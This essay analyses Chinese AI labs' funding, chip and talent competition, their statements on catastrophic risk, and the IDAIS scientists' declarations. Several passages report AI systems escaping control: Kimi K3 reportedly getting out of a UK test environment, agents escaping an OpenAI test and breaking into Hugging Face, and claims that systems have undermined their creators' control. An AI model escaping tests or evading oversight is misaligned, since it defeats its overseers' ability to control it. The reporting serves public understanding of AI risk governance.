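Liang told investors that China had far too many companies building foundation models, the large general models that other products depend on, and that the United States had perhaps three. In The Low Down's translation, he called China's situation somewhat wasteful, because the companies all do the same work and spread their resources thin. He said the prospect of high margins had attracted them all, and they might stop when they found the business was not very profitable. He expected three or four to remain in real competition. In 2024 he had predicted that two or three of DeepSeek's six start-up rivals might survive.

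Liang had just sold shares, so a forecast of fewer rivals suited him. His reasoning suited him less, because he told the buyers that model companies could never take most of the profits from AI. He expected several companies to survive and said that nobody could keep AI to themselves, whereas someone who expected the first lab with AGI to win everything would predict a single survivor.

DeepSeek's conduct has matched this so far. Liang said it publishes the same models it runs itself and that he would probably publish even the strongest. He hoped competitors would manage to run them and worried only that they might run them badly. He thought Zhipu published its models because it felt chased, not because it wanted to, though Zhipu might well disagree. If DeepSeek stopped publishing once it had a model capable of continual learning, that would suggest it had come to see an early lead as worth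 protecting.

Liang expected low profits to drive some companies out of the market, and he described no role for regulators in that process. The state's investments could still influence which companies survive.

### DeepSeek's investors

Liang said that DeepSeek, unlike AT&T's research laboratory Bell Labs, has to earn its own money because the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk warns against taking this remark literally and says he was probably reassuring investors that he would manage the company's finances soundly.

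Two days after the meeting, TMTPost reported that a state fund for the chip industry would be a lead investor alongside Alibaba and Tencent. Cailian Press (2026), in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地*, found in company records that a different state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, had invested instead, with a stake of about 0.28%.

A second and larger funding round followed. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* obtained the details, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

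| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Share from all state investors | 2% | About 27% |

The national AI fund got better terms than the other outside investors in the first round. 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, reports that the others had to invest through a partnership managed by Liang, received no voting rights, and had to keep their shares for five years. The fund bought its 0.28% stake directly, with voting rights and no five-year lock-up, though the stake is too small to decide a vote.

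Liang's remark was narrowly true of the first round, because the fund bought shares and did not give DeepSeek a grant. By October, though, the remark described DeepSeek's position poorly. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, had supplied roughly 28 billion yuan of the second round. They may want a profit, a national champion or both. Policy would be the more likely motive if they accepted worse terms than private investors or made DeepSeek promise to use Chinese chips.

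Tencent's investment is hard to explain as part of a winner-takes-all race. The company develops its own models and employs Yao Shunyu to lead its research, yet put 20 billion yuan into a competitor, at first without voting rights. A company that thought it could win such a race alone would be unlikely to give a rival so much money for chips, though Tencent might have bought the shares as insurance against losing.

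Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public. 智东西 reports that both companies' shares had fallen sharply by October 2026, partly because early investors sold when their lock-ups ended. DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round partway through, partly because of fear that the AI boom might end. That fear is a reason to raise money early whatever a company plans to build.

DeepSeek may soon join them on the stock market. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reports that analysts saw the funding round as preparation for an imminent listing. 陈 says Liang used a five-year lock-up to select investors who did not want quick profits, but according to 智东西, the lock-up ends early if DeepSeek goes public.

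### Competition for researchers

Liang told investors that a stable team was his only core interest and that losing it was probably DeepSeek's biggest risk. He said AI talent in general was not scarce, so he was worried about losing these particular people. In 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a fuller selection from the transcript, he said the first funding round had greatly reduced this risk because staff held valuable share options. According to 虎嗅网, he also claimed that far fewer people had left DeepSeek than had left its competitors.

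This helps explain why DeepSeek took outside money after years without it. Liang still insisted that money was not a problem, but investors had put a high price on the shares his researchers stood to receive. That would help keep them from leaving for other labs, whether those labs wanted them to work on AGI or to improve products.

The best-documented hires are from American companies. Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, mentions Yao's move from OpenAI to Tencent. It adds that ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind in February 2025 to head research at Seed, and that Alibaba reportedly hired Hao Zhou from DeepMind. These cases are little evidence of how often Chinese labs hire from one another.

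CNBC argues that such recruits increasingly bring the American vision of AGI with them. Yao said his personal goal was a "long-term AGI organization" in China, though he also spoke of untapped potential worth trillions of dollars. If CNBC is right, American influence could strengthen the pursuit of AGI in China even where nobody is trying to beat the United States.

A lab's job openings give some indication of its priorities. DeepSeek began a large recruitment drive after its first funding round, and Cailian Press lists openings in coding agents, search, computing infrastructure and industry-specific data. Coding agents are part of Liang's plan for models that help build their successors. Search and industry data seem more like product work, though specialist data can also improve a general model. If a lab moved most of its new staff from such work to continual learning, that would be stronger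 evidence of a race to AGI.

### Competition for chips

American export controls limit how many advanced chips reach China, and Chinese labs bid against one another for those that do. 智东西 reports that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round. That is more than five times the price in most countries. The increase was another reason DeepSeek doubled the size of the round.

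At the Chinese price of 19 million yuan per server, the whole second funding round, one of China's largest, would buy about 44,000 chips and leave nothing for buildings, power or staff. Liang had said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 similar chips.

Money doesn't guarantee chips, either. In May, Liang said that his purchasing department would be doing extremely well to spend 20 billion yuan that year, because chips were so hard to find at a reasonable price. When supply can't grow, extra money for every lab mostly drives up prices. Labs with less money then get fewer chips, even if nobody meant to hurt them.

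Huawei's chips are an alternative, but they are scarce too. Liang said the limit was how many Huawei could make. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to "bigger internet companies", probably ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Liang reckoned that four of them did the work of one Nvidia chip, so DeepSeek's allocation was equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. In the unconfirmed transcript quoted by ChinaTalk, he said that the bigger companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

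DeepSeek's second funding round brought in two investors that could help it compete, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC. 智东西 expects such investors to bring DeepSeek closer to its suppliers, but the reported terms include no commitment to supply it with chips.

American pressure explains the chip shortage better than it explains the labs' demand for chips. Dina (2026) argues in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* that this pressure is also fuelling China's investment boom. The pressure certainly makes each project more expensive, but the labs would need chips for research and customers even without export controls.

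Lifting the export controls on chips would help show what motivates the labs. Labs that used most of the additional chips to train larger models would probably be competing over capability, while labs that used most of them to serve more users would more likely be competing for customers. This is hard to judge now because labs don't have enough chips for all the training they would like to do.

### The pace of releases and safety testing

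DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, planned the full version for mid-July and released V4.1 Flash in September. These dates show steady work, but judging whether DeepSeek was responding to competitors would require their release dates too.

Liang said that DeepSeek's staff seldom work overtime and that the company tries to leave half of their time free for research they choose themselves. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, contrasts this with "996", the practice of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. ChinaTalk also commented that Liang doesn't sound like someone racing against time. But the account of working hours is Liang's own, and he also told investors that he would ideally spend their money on chips within six months. The chip shortage may limit DeepSeek's pace more than its working hours do.

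None of this shows whether competition has shortened safety testing. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors. That suggests the subject was not a priority for anyone there, but it doesn't show how long DeepSeek tests its models.

Labs could provide much better evidence by publishing when they finished training each model, how long testers had with it and when they released it. If testing became shorter whenever another Chinese lab was about to launch a model, domestic competition would be the likely cause. If it became shorter mainly before American launches, rivalry with the United States would be a better explanation.

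## What the labs say and do about catastrophic risk

### Liang's silence

The dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's meeting with investors, even though he described a plan for machines that design their own successors. ChinaTalk noted the omission, and the leaked transcript confirms it. Liang used the word "risk" only about business, for instance when he called losing his team DeepSeek's biggest risk. None of the investors' questions in the transcript was about misuse or loss of control.

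Some of what he said comes close to familiar worries about AI. He said that a model able to learn on the job could replace employees, but he didn't say what would happen to them. He also said that any company trying to keep all the profit from AI would lose to a rival content with a smaller share. He meant this as business strategy, not as a warning about concentrated power. He thought better training could reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, but called them a product problem and not a priority.

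ChinaTalk suggests that Liang may worry less than others about where a race could lead, because he seems to think AGI is worth pursuing for its own sake. The transcript supports this a little, since Liang opened his talk with DeepSeek's goodwill towards the world rather than with any danger. But he spent much of the talk answering questions investors had already asked, so he didn't choose most of the subjects. A founder who has just raised money also has little reason to tell shareholders what might go wrong, so his silence doesn't reveal what he thinks in private.

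DeepSeek discusses risk slightly more in its research. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a recent DeepSeek paper, co-authored by Liang, that warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". An untrustworthy agent might evade its instructions or simply make mistakes. This is a warning about control in a broad sense, much weaker than a forecast of catastrophe.

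### DeepSeek's warning at Wuzhen

In November 2025, six months before the investor meeting, Victor Chen represented DeepSeek at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government holds each year in Wuzhen. He shared the stage with the founders of five other technology companies. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* gives the discussion in English.

Chen divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a different duty in each. For the next three to five years, he said, people and AI would be in a "honeymoon phase", and companies should spread the technology cheaply. In five to ten years AI would start to take jobs, and companies should act as "whistleblowers" who tell the public which jobs and skills will disappear first. In ten to twenty years AI might replace most jobs and disrupt the social order, and companies should then act as "guardians of humanity", at least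 protecting people's safety and helping to rebuild that order.

He did not think the Industrial Revolution was a reassuring precedent. He argued that its machines only assisted human intelligence, so new jobs appeared as old ones disappeared. But he saw AI as intelligence itself, which could become smarter than people and a "subject" in society.

Chen called himself optimistic about technology but pessimistic about society. He saw no real way to slow AI development, because some company would always go ahead. He argued that a company seeking exceptional profits from AI must capture the value created when AI replaces human labour, and concluded that replacing most jobs would mark the AI revolution's success.

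This was a stark warning for an AI company to give in public, but it was mostly about job loss. Chen did not mention misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking. He came close to warning about loss of control when he said that AI might become smarter than people and that companies must protect human safety. But he did not describe systems that people cannot stop, and he did not mention extinction.

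Under his plan, the guardians would be the same companies that profit from replacing workers and that, by his own account, cannot slow down. He did not explain how they would behave differently once the danger arrived.

Feng Ji, who runs the video game studio Game Science, told the audience that DeepSeek had made him more optimistic. He feared that a few companies would use AI to monopolise markets and bully others, and he saw DeepSeek's cheap, open models as a "Chinese answer" to that. The transcript then attributes a passage about empowering ordinary people to Chen, but it is probably Feng's, because it continues a list of two challenges that he had just begun.

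Other lab leaders have said less. At AGI-Next, Yang Zhilin mentioned fear only when quoting a response from the Kimi model that fear must not halt progress. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, went further in July 2025 by joining scientists in signing a declaration that future AI might escape human control.

### Written promises

Chinese companies have made more specific commitments in writing than in speeches. *Special Edition*, Concordia AI's account of the 2025 World AI Conference, is the main source on two of the three documents below. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, helped write one of the documents, so it is not a neutral judge of that one.

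| Document | Who signed or wrote it | What it promises or proposes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu signed; MiniMax and 01.AI joined later | Set and publish limits for severe risks; do not develop or release a model that would exceed them | Whether a company has published its limits |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024, updated July 2025 | 17 Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them; five more by July 2025 | Safety teams and tests, secure data and infrastructure, transparency, work on frontier risks, international exchange | Brief summaries of common practices |
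| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it; no company signed | Red lines and early warning signs for seven dangers | The laboratory's published tests of 18 models |

The Seoul commitments are the strictest of the three because they require a company to say in advance what would make it hold a model back. Signatories were supposed to publish these limits by the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI describes the July 2025 framework as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. If that is right, no Chinese signatory had published anything comparable by the deadline. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty.

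The December 2024 commitments cover far more of the Chinese industry but are less demanding. An industry alliance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, organised them. The July 2025 update widened the sixth commitment, which had been about research on frontier safety. Companies now also promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. But the text does not define these risks, and it no longer mentions agents or robots.

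The promise is so vague that a company could set up a safety team that tests mainly for politically forbidden content and still say it had complied. The organisers have published summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia AI finds them fairly generic and says they reveal little about what any single company does. The five newcomers also tell us little about AGI developers, since Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity.

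The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and the manipulation of people. It also covers four dangers that concern loss of control more directly: AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion among AI systems. For each danger, it defines a red line that a model should not cross and earlier signs that a model is getting close.

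This list overlaps with DeepSeek's plans. Liang wants a model that can develop its own next version, and the framework treats such research as a danger when people no longer control it. A developer that followed the framework would have to work out how much human direction the research still needs. But the framework is a guideline, so DeepSeek is free to ignore it.

Compliance with the framework would be easier to check than with the industry commitments. Researchers can download an open-weight model and test it without the company's permission, although they cannot see which tests the company ran before release or how it responded to bad results. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, though a voluntary assessment is a weaker check than one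 the developer must pass.

### Moonshot's limit on hacking

When Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said that it had deliberately weakened the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills.

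Moonshot published the results of its own test, in which models find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of the models' hacking ability but did not reverse it.

The company also said it aims not to publish open weights in future that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This threshold for withholding a model rises as other developers' best models get better at hacking, so Moonshot could publish a more dangerous model than before and still keep its word.

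If the frontier includes closed American models, the limit may not yet have much effect. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to build a complete attack on a known software flaw. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with Moonshot's 81.0%, which comes from a different test.

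In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment from Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026).

AsiaOne does not link the October changes to that finding, and Moonshot may have had another reason for them. A week before the announcement, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, along with limits on tools that find security flaws. Moonshot was about to offer its model weights worldwide, so it had good reason to show that it was being careful.

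### Open weights

Chinese developers argue that open weights make people safer because security teams can inspect a model, adapt it and use it to defend their own systems. An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said it used Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

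The objection is that a developer cannot take back a published model and loses most of its power to monitor users or update the safeguards. Someone with hacking data could try to train the missing skills back into K3.1 Pro. The developer of an open model therefore has to find its dangerous abilities before release, while the owner of a closed model can still restrict access afterwards.

Liang did not discuss this with his investors. He told them he saw no benefit in keeping models closed, and he raised only considerations about business or DeepSeek's mission. He expects to publish even his strongest models and described no ability that would make him hold one back. This is a considerable gap because his plan ends with AI that can do everything people can do.

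### Why the labs say so little

Not everyone at DeepSeek dismisses the dangers of AI. Chen told a large audience that AI might surpass people and that somebody would have to protect them. Liang may be more skeptical of the dangers. He expects gradual progress, so he may assume there will be time to deal with problems as they come.

Political caution probably explains some of the silence in public, but not the silence at Liang's meeting. He was speaking privately and was willing to raise delicate subjects, since he told the investors that DeepSeek could buy "noncompliant" chips. Chen's speech also shows that a Chinese company can talk about mass unemployment and threats to human safety at a government event, although he did not criticise official policy on these matters, which would be more dangerous.

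A shortage of chips and money explains Chinese labs' limited safety testing better than it explains their silence about catastrophic risk. They have less of both than American labs, which must limit how much safety research they can do. But mentioning a danger requires neither, and writing down what would stop a release requires no chips. Liang says DeepSeek's staff also have time for research they choose themselves, so if few of them study loss of control, the reason is more likely a lack of interest than a lack of resources.

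Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, as doubting that Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Xu said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks too, but he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would gain if those developers sped up.

The results for Kimi K3 give Xu's explanation some support, at least for hacking. So does the timing of Moonshot's limit, which came only after K3 had rivalled the best American models on general benchmarks. If Chinese labs have said little mainly because their models lag, others should start to publish limits as they catch up. But a lag is a weak excuse for a company that plans to build AGI, since Liang puts DeepSeek only one to two years behind and good safety tests take time to design.

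Thorbecke adds that differences in vocabulary may explain some of the apparent silence. She cites Zilan Qian's argument that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use other words for it. People who search Chinese speeches for the American terms could likewise miss discussion of the risks.

Lab leaders may also regard safety as the state's task. The government already requires companies to register models before a public launch, and in May 2026 it told developers of AI agents to get better at blocking and correcting improper behaviour. A government institute collects the industry's safety promises, and a state-backed laboratory wrote the most detailed safety framework. A lab in such a system can easily come to treat safety as a matter of following rules.

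No lab leader quoted here says this outright, and Chen said companies have a duty to protect humanity. But he placed that duty ten to twenty years away, which leaves today's labs with little to do except spread the technology. The lag and the state's role together explain why lab leaders say little about catastrophic risk better than disbelief or fear of the censors does, although both explanations rest more on circumstances than on the founders' statements.

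### AGI without superintelligence

Another possibility is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A lab that expected AI to stop at roughly human level would worry about jobs and say little about machines escaping control. Most of Chen's warning would fit that view.

The labs' working definition of AGI is modest. Tang Jie spoke of machines only "a little bit stronger than humans". Even Liang's plan, in which AI learns to improve itself, ends with robots that do housework and look after old people.

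But the same people have also contradicted this. When an investor asked Liang whether AI that learns from human data could go beyond human knowledge, Liang said it could and gave the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that had played a move no person had seen before. He allowed that AI might have a ceiling but said nobody could see one yet. Chen expected AI to become smarter than people and said progress becomes "discontinuous" once AI passes certain thresholds. Eddie Wu has named superintelligence as Alibaba's goal, and Tang has spoken of Zhipu's research on it.

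The suggestion is therefore wrong about several of the most important companies. A narrower version is more plausible, that founders expect AI to surpass people but keep serving them. This would explain how Liang can welcome a model that builds its own successor and then talk about household robots. Chen does not fit even this version, because he expects AI to become a "subject" in society. Liang or Wu may hold the narrower view, but neither has explained in these talks why a system more capable than its makers would keep doing what they want.

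## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Lab leaders have said little about loss of control, but several prominent Chinese scientists have warned of it in statements they signed with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The dialogues have taken place five times since October 2023.

### How the Dialogues work

Four scientists founded the series. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The other two are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who also won the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

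Western non-profits organise the meetings. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, ran the first one with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, FAR.AI Staff (2023) named human extinction among the outcomes they hoped to help prevent. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project of FAR.AI and started to separate from it in late 2024. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The Shanghai meeting also had two Chinese hosts, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

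Heide also co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to such events. It presents them as a way to reduce large-scale risks and draws on research about track II diplomacy, in which people from different countries talk without formally representing their governments. Organisers with that aim have good reason to invite influential people who are likely to agree on something, which makes the participants a poor sample of opinion.

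The participants turn their discussions into a statement, sign it and usually take it to people in power. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) reports that in Venice they presented their statement to a group of policymakers on the second day. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that in London they drafted and signed a statement within three days. Everyone signs the same text, and the published versions don't record who proposed or resisted a passage.

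### The five statements

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They asked governments to require the registration of models above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies. They also wanted red lines, with immediate shutdown for any system that crossed one and for all its copies. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

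*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release by Russell's centre, CHAI, gives the statement in both languages. In the English version, AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while in the Chinese version it will (将). This may be only a loose translation, but the Chinese version does not soften the warning.

In March 2024, the group met in Beijing and proposed the red lines set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI systems should not:

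- copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and assist;
- act to increase their own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

The rule on self-improvement also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so Liang Wenfeng's plan for DeepSeek would comply with it only if people approved and helped create each new version.

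The Beijing signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. They also wanted countries to pass an international audit of their AI rules before their companies could sell abroad. The next day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the officials may only have been polite to eminent guests.

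The Venice meeting, in September 2024, was about how to enforce such limits. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase that had already appeared in the Oxford statement. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduces their recommendations:

- An international body would bring together national safety authorities and make sure that states adopted basic precautions, such as registering models.
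- Developers would watch for early signs that a model was nearing a red line. For advanced systems, they would submit a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the chance of harm is low.
- Global funds would pay for independent research on safety and on ways for states to check one another's claims, for instance through mechanisms built into AI chips. The funds would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development spending.

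In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories said that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI notes that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The signatories again asked for safety tests before and after release and for research on systems that are safe by design. They also wanted global red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders could verify, whereas the Beijing list had mostly concerned what systems can do. Rules about behaviour give less warning than rules about ability, though behaviour is easier to observe.

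The London meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, turned to the misuse of AI. The full statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that, within a year, criminals, terrorists and lone individuals with minimal resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Loss of control appears only near the end of the statement, as one of the broader risks ahead.

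Their demands were more practical than before. They wanted governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They also wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, to test models with dangerous hacking abilities and delay their release where necessary. For open-weight models, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Moonshot AI applied the same method to hacking knowledge six months later.

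The English text says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so neither pair of figures can be a careful estimate.

### Why the emphasis changed

The simplest explanation for the change in London is that the danger from hackers had become more immediate. The signatories said that leading AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Scientists who had asked governments to prepare in advance would naturally focus on a threat they expected within a year.

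The change also made diplomacy easier. China and the United States can both oppose terrorists and criminals without accusing each other or admitting that their own labs might lose control of a system. The London statement covers only attacks by non-state actors.

Someone who thinks loss of control is far-fetched could have agreed with almost all of the London text, but would have found the Shanghai text harder to accept. The London text is therefore weaker evidence that the signatories worry about loss of control, though it doesn't show that they stopped worrying about it. The time horizon shrinks from "the coming decades" in Oxford to "the next year" in London, but the London deadline is for hacking, so the change shouldn't be read as a forecast of AGI.

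### The Chinese signatories

The table lists the China-based signatories from the first four meetings and their main posts. It draws mostly on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Signatory | Post | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean, Tsinghua and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
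| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean, Tsinghua | ✓ | ✓ | Lists differ | ✓ |
| Xue Lan | Dean, Tsinghua | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; Tsinghua | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| He Tianxing | Assistant professor, Tsinghua; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Xu Wei | Professor, Tsinghua; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | | | | ✓ |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | | ✓ | ✓ | |
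| Gao Qiqi | Professor, Fudan University | | | | ✓ |
| Pan Xudong | Associate professor, Fudan University | | | | ✓ |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | | ✓ | | |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director, Beijing Academy of AI | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Lu Chaochao | Researcher, Shanghai AI Laboratory | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Yang Chao | Researcher, Shanghai AI Laboratory | | | ✓ | |
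| Fu Jie | Researcher, Shanghai AI Laboratory | | | | ✓ |
| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | | | | ✓ |
| Hu Naying | Senior staff, CAICT | | | | ✓ |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | | | | ✓ |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu | | ✓ | | |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu; professor, Tsinghua | | | ✓ | |
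| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | | ✓ | | |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun | | | | ✓ |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Edward Tian | Chairman, AsiaInfo and China Broadband Capital | | ✓ | | |

FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang Ya-Qin among the Venice signatories, but the IDAIS list omits him. For London, Tsinghua IIIS names Yao and Zhang.

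Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun, all leading figures at Chinese frontier labs, each signed one statement. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four. The signatories from American labs were less senior. Sam Bowman signed twice as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, and Dan Hendrycks signed in Shanghai while advising xAI. No executive of a leading American lab signed.

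Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang, as the founder of Z.ai (Zhipu's other name), among that appeal's first supporters. This suggests he didn't sign in Venice merely to be polite. But he has continued to pursue superintelligence, so he evidently sees no contradiction between building such systems and asking for limits on them. If Zhipu published a budget that gave a third of its research spending to safety, that would be much stronger evidence of the company's priorities than either signature.

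Of the 25 people in the table, at least two have formal roles advising the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council and places Zeng Yi on a national committee on AI governance. Xue once chaired what appears to be the same committee, which in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work for a government research institute, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister. That makes five people with close ties to the state, not counting the heads of state-backed laboratories. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, signed none of the first four statements.

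### Signatures as evidence of belief

Silicon UK reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part in the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there about AI safety. But everyone present had accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks, and a Chinese scientist who thought the subject absurd would probably have declined. Knowing how many people declined, and why, would be better evidence of Chinese opinion than another list of signatures.

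The Shanghai list grew partly because five of its 15 Chinese signatories worked at the two host institutes. An assistant professor may find it awkward to refuse to sign a statement that his dean helped launch. Yet Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the hosts, attended the meeting and isn't on the list, although two of his researchers are. He may have objected to something in the text or missed the signing.

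Many of the signatories are also unusually senior. Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter of praise, so Yao can probably speak more freely than a young engineer. Officials may listen to him, but he doesn't decide when DeepSeek releases a model. The people who make such decisions at the largest Chinese labs are mostly absent from the dialogues.

The signatories have closer ties to the labs than their job titles suggest. Yao's undergraduate programme trains people who go on to leading AI start-ups, and Zhang Ya-Qin's institute has set up a joint research centre with ByteDance. Many lab researchers must at least be familiar with the signatories' warnings. That doesn't mean they agree, and the researchers who met foreign visitors in spring 2026 had little to say about such risks.

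Chinese officials have evidently tolerated these warnings about AI risk. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, according to Singer and colleagues, and universities keep their research in line with national aims. Tsinghua nevertheless published the full London statement on its website. It also publicised a speech by Xue Lan at a meeting on Capitol Hill, under the headline *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

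A sceptic can reply that they tolerate it because scientists who call for international cooperation help China argue for a say in global AI rules. On this view, the statements show which warnings suit Chinese diplomacy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American non-profit that works on extinction risk, is too quick to treat remarks by Chinese officials and prominent figures as evidence of a desire to coordinate on AI.

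But the government's permission is some evidence that China's leaders don't see fears of extinction and loss of control as a Western trick to slow the country down. If they did, they would have reason to stop a leading university from spreading those fears in Chinese, and they could have done so while still encouraging talk of cooperation. The permission doesn't show that they share the scientists' fears.

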